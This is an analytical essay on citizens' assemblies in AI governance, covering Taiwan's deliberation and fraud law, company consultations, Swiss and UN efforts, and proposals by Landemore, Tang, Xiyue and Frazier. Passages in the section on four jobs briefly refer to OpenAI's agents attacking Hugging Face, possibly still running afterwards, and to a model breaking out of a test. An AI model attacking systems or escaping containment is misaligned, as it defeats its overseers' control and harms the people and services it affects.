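The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid responses, from fewer than one in a hundred of those invited. The organisers chose participants from these respondents to match the population by age, sex and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. The group was much less representative in education and work. About 88 per cent had been to college, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the organisers had aimed for roughly half. The group included few people who rarely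 go online, who may be easier to fool.

Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, then met in 44 groups of about ten. Instead of a human moderator, each group had software from Stanford University that queued speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet members to talk and produced a live transcript. Each group also chose questions for a panel of experts. This format was cheap and quick, but participants had only one afternoon for four broad subjects. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists them in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*: whether to rely on self-regulation or government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, to help users and to raise standards. Scam advertisements were not a separate subject.

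The organisers surveyed everyone before and after the discussion. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI fell from about 90 to 85.5 per cent. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent, perhaps because participants had learned of reasons against it. Afterwards, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear the *primary* responsibility for reliable information, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should. At least seven in ten must have agreed with both statements, so the survey did not settle the first question on the agenda.

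### How much of the law came from the assembly?

Tang recalls three ideas from individual groups. One group proposed that platforms label every advertisement as a probable scam unless someone had signed it digitally under a verified identity. Another proposed that a platform repay the full loss of any user who fell for an unsigned investment scam. A third suggested slowing connections to foreign platforms that ignored the rules, so that their business would go elsewhere without outright censorship. According to Tang, all three ideas passed the final vote, more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the package, and the rest could live with it.

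The ministry's published results, however, contain no question about signed advertisements, repayment of losses or slower connections, and no vote on a package. Several other questions, including the one on fines, did get about 85 per cent. The groups may well have proposed what Tang remembers, but the survey does not show that 85 per cent of the assembly endorsed it.

The dates also make the assembly look less decisive.

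| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Interior ministry approves fines for platforms that leave up fraudulent investment advertisements |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang urges legislators to pass amendments on electronic signatures |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 17 April 2024 | The ministry discusses the results with large technology companies |
| May 2024 | Legislature amends the electronic signature law; cabinet approves the anti-fraud bills |
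| 12 July 2024 | Legislature passes the fraud prevention act |
| 22 May 2025 | The ministry announces its first fine under the act |

Taipei Times (2023) reported that platforms already had to take down a fraudulent investment advertisement within 24 hours of being notified by the police, or pay NT$120,000 (about US$4,000) each time. In early March 2024 Tang said that the economics ministry had agreed to hand over its authority to regulate large advertising platforms. The idea of using electronic signatures to tackle scams was also circulating before any citizen suggested it.

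The cabinet's bills went further than the 2023 rules. They proposed fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million for platforms that had no legal representative in Taiwan or refused to remove an advertisement, and bandwidth limits for severe violations (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). The bandwidth limits closely resemble the third group's idea. But the package also contained longer prison sentences and new police surveillance powers, which nobody had asked the citizens about.

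Tang says officials read the discussions on the Stanford platform before drafting the act, and did so in the "old-fashioned" way, without the experimental AI tool they planned to use later to explain the results to the public. So the citizens probably contributed some details and gave legislators more confidence that strict rules would be popular. Nobody outside the government can say much more without a draft of the bill from before 23 March. In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, the ministry had promised only to treat the citizens' views as "important references". According to Participedia, the ministry had commissioned the exercise to help set standards for evaluating AI, so the fraud law was something of a by-product.

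Legislators hardly deliberated on the fraud prevention bills. Chung (2024), in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, reported that the final vote took place on 12 July, two months after the cabinet sent the bills to the legislature. According to a Taipei Times editorial (2024), the bills passed "without much debate" and the cabinet did not expect to carry them out fully until the following year.

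The act is binding law, and the government has enforced it. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms must disclose who published and paid for an advertisement, and when a person's likeness in it is AI-generated. Meta received the first fine, NT$1 million, for failing to name the people behind two Facebook advertisements, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025).

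According to official figures cited by Tang, deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025. The act surely contributed, but the government was also running a much larger campaign. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from a US defence department study centre, credits that campaign with halving the money lost to online scams within a year. The campaign included AI tools for detecting suspicious bank accounts and a website where people could report scam advertisements.

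### Public input that companies commissioned

In 2023, Taiwan's ministry had joined a programme of "alignment assemblies" run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project with partners including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies were trying similar methods themselves. Landemore, who advised one of these experiments, reviews them in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic then trained a model on the answers and found it less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment in one country. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution",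 which sets out how its model Claude should behave. A small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and from Claude, but without a comparable public process.

In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from almost 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of gathering public views on AI. Landemore, the programme's adviser, says that nothing came of it on the scale the company could have supported. Meta went further by holding deliberations. In 2022, it worked with Stanford to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It then held two forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants. They discussed subjects such as what chatbots should tell their users and how long companies should keep data.

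These exercises showed that a company can organise a large discussion across borders and languages. But the company chose the question each time and could ignore the answer. None of the questions was about whether to delay a model, where the company's interests and the public's are most likely to conflict. Years earlier, when it was still called Facebook, Meta had tried a more binding arrangement that let users vote on some of its policies. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, recalls that it failed because of low turnout.

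### Forty citizens in Switzerland

In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly in person, without using AI. According to its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre sent letters to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were available for two weekends, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics.

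The members heard from experts and two members of parliament on the first weekend and chose eight subjects. On the second, they narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether companies and users follow ethical rules.

Although 63 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, the members made no proposal specifically about frontier AI or its pace. They wrote in their preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and asked for limits on how far it could make decisions by itself. They spent their four days on matters closer to everyday life. That was a reasonable choice given their open agenda, but anyone who wants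 an assembly's view on a slowdown will have to ask for it directly.

The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. The professor who gave the main introduction to AI worked for the centre that had convened the assembly, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL named as an example. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and nothing suggests that anyone steered them towards the funding proposal. Still, the organisers could easily have arranged a second introduction from someone outside the university.

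No public authority had promised to respond to the proposals, and the centre presents them as a basis for further discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* reports that several American exercises are under way at state or local level, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and panels in Utah.

### Landemore's three tiers

Politicians and company heads have had years to consider more ambitious versions. Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for assemblies in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* (2023), three months after the first open letter calling for a pause. By the summer of 2026, Landemore had concluded that there might not be time for the full process she wanted, so she divided it into three tiers.

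1. AI chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Other AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI within months, showing where regions disagreed.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another in online groups, with AI as the facilitator, and correct or replace parts of it.
3. Countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and send the results to a global citizens' assembly. It could approve, amend or discard the earlier drafts.

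The plan is sensible because the deadline is unknown. The world will at least have a draft if AI advances as quickly as she fears, and the slower, better process can take over if there is more time. The plan also makes good use of the companies' reach. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, more people than any government or international body can talk to at once.

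However, the questions are too broad to guide a slowdown. A more useful question would be, for example, how much risk of losing control of AI people would accept to get new medicines a year sooner.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users don't represent humanity as a whole. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. But the corrections took many decades. If the companies act on the first draft within months, the people it left out will have little chance to change it before then.

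### Who checks the summary?

Landemore's first tier relies on AI models to summarise hundreds of millions of answers, which she acknowledges is dangerous. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 leading models, whose values were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

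Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, explains how AI summaries of public comments can mislead even when the models aren't biased. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary that is quite accurate overall could fold those 200 comments into a general category or omit them, though they may be the most useful. A summary can also make a real split look like agreement. These errors are hard to notice because nobody has read all the responses.

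Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their comments and let them object. He also wants independent testers to check that AI summaries preserve minority views as well as summaries written by people do, and he would bar any tool that fails. These are good rules, but he thinks most public bodies lack the staff to enforce them and will depend on whatever their suppliers sell them.

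If an AI company's chatbot ran a consultation about AI, the company would have a stake in the result. OpenAI's chatbot, for example, would be asking people whether OpenAI should slow down. Even if the company did this honestly, its critics might not believe the result. It would help if the company used its chatbot only to reach people, while an outside group wrote the questions and published the anonymised answers so that others could summarise them with different models and compare the summaries.

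### Should company heads be the ones to start?

Landemore appeals to Amodei, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg because she thinks they may be better placed than elected leaders to start a global deliberation. Karpf does not want the industry to design its own supervision, and he would find it strange to look to its executives for a check on its power. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

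Karpf is right that a company head should not make the final decision. A company head who sets the pace can change it when a rival catches up, and voters cannot remove him. But the objection is weaker against a company that pays for a consultation and gives up control over the questions and the results. Karpf's alternative, stricter enforcement by regulators, does not settle what the public wants them to enforce. His position is compatible with company-funded consultation if companies help to gather opinions and governments have a duty to act on them.

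### The stag hunt and the witness

A slowdown also requires rivals to trust one another. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang argued that an independent citizens' assembly could help build that trust. They begin with a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed everyone for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. Each could instead run after a hare, a small but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who suspects the others will leave has good reason to leave first.

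In the stag hunt analogy, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead for one company or country. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of each outcome to a laboratory with one rival.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both slow down. But suppose one laboratory puts the chance that its rival will slow down at *p*. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so a laboratory that wants a joint slowdown will keep racing if it thinks the chance is only 50%. It will slow down without being forced to once it trusts its rival enough.

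Landemore and Tang think the same game is being played between companies and between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the fear that China will win as their main argument against binding rules at home, so an agreement between the two countries would also take an excuse away from the companies.

They want to create enough trust through verification and a witness every party believes. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could report whether a company is keeping to its pace. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the thresholds they use, which will not reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. The assembly would supply the credibility the evaluators lack.

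The argument depends heavily on the table's value of 3 for racing alone. If racing alone is worth 5, because whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage, then racing is better whatever the rival does. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust does not help. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all spoke in favour of pacing within a short time of one another, which suggests that they may see a stag hunt. The American president has called AI a race that his country must win, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang are probably right that many people exaggerate the conflict, but describing a better outcome cannot settle how much a government values a lead.

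Members of an assembly would also be vouching for something they could not observe. They would have to rely on evaluators to tell them whether a company had secretly trained a larger model. They could still choose the thresholds and check that the evaluators had the access they needed, which would solve part of the problem. The Chinese government would want to know who selected the members and who briefed them. It might also refuse to let organisers recruit freely in China, and an assembly without Chinese members would do little to reassure China.

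### Four different jobs

To help sort out what citizens could usefully do, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs that people tend to lump together as AI governance: setting values, diagnosing technical incidents, responding to emergencies, and reviewing afterwards whether the authorities acted properly. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a good test of this division.

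Citizens should not try to diagnose such an attack. Specialists have to read the logs, work out what the agents did and find out whether any are still running, possibly within hours. The work may also involve secret information, such as an unrepaired security flaw, that would help other attackers if one of 100 members disclosed it, and giving members more time to learn would not remove that danger.

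The emergency response is also too urgent for an assembly, but an assembly could set limits on it in advance, when there is time to discuss them calmly. For instance, it could let officials shut down a company's models for 72 hours without a court order but require one for anything longer. Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to the value questions behind those limits, such as how much disruption to accept for a small reduction in the risk of a disaster. She cites the French climate convention, whose members weighed fairness against emissions, although the convention also showed how much trouble citizens have when nobody calculates the effects of their choices.

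Reviewing the response afterwards is harder than she suggests. Members can judge whether officials stayed within the limits only if they know what happened, and the company and the security agencies may want to keep much of that secret. Secrecy also made it impossible for outsiders to assess the American reviews of dangerous virus research. The law that sets up a review would need to require the technical investigators to publish their findings, with an independent judge deciding what they may leave out. Otherwise the members would have to rely on what the investigators chose to tell them.

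This division also addresses the common complaint that ordinary people know too little about AI. They can't explain why a model broke out of a test, but neither can most ministers, who still have to decide how to respond. The proposals of Landemore and Tang fit this division fairly well, as long as the assembly sets the terms of a slowdown and evaluators measure compliance.

### What the United Nations can decide

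Landemore would like the United Nations to convene the global assembly at the end of her third tier. The UN already has two bodies for AI, created by General Assembly resolution in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. Under the resolution, the assessment must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The experts can report that AI systems are becoming harder to control, but they cannot recommend a particular treaty or order a company to stop training a system.

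The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others, was held in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to be held in New York in 2027. Participants can compare their policies and look for common ground, but they cannot adopt binding rules. Both bodies also exclude military AI, so they cannot address one of the main reasons Washington and Beijing distrust each other.

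Citizens have no formal place in this arrangement. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. The coalition launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, published recommendations for the next dialogue at the end of July and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Local discussions could reach people a chatbot survey would miss. But their recommendations would go to a forum that can only hold discussions, and the coalition would still need particular governments to promise a response.

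Landemore accepts that her global constitution would have no legal force. She hopes it would gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it and countries that ignored it would face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research and chip supply deals. Those penalties could be effective, but only a country or company that controls the research or the chips can impose them. The United States controls a good deal of both, so the plan needs the consent of one of the governments it is supposed to restrain. The Universal Declaration has also had almost 80 years to gain influence, whereas Landemore doubts that there is much time and wants her first draft within months.

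### A lottery with federal contracts behind it

Frazier's proposal of June 2026 is narrower and better addresses the problem of power. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years on a People's AI Constitution Council. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts, and he thinks private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

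The citizens would choose between finished texts, so they could concentrate on values and leave most of the drafting to specialists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behave and tell the council when new abilities made a constitution inadequate. This is close to Xiyue's division of labour, with a condition on public money to enforce it.

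Frazier designed the council to decide how models behave, not how quickly companies develop them. A government could adapt it by also asking the members how long a company must wait, or what it must demonstrate, before the government buys that company's next model. The members would already be trained, so they could take up these questions at once, whereas a new assembly would spend much of its time learning the basics. However, the centre would choose much of what the members learned, with help from industry experts. A president who opposed a slowdown could also decline to write the council's answer into any contract.
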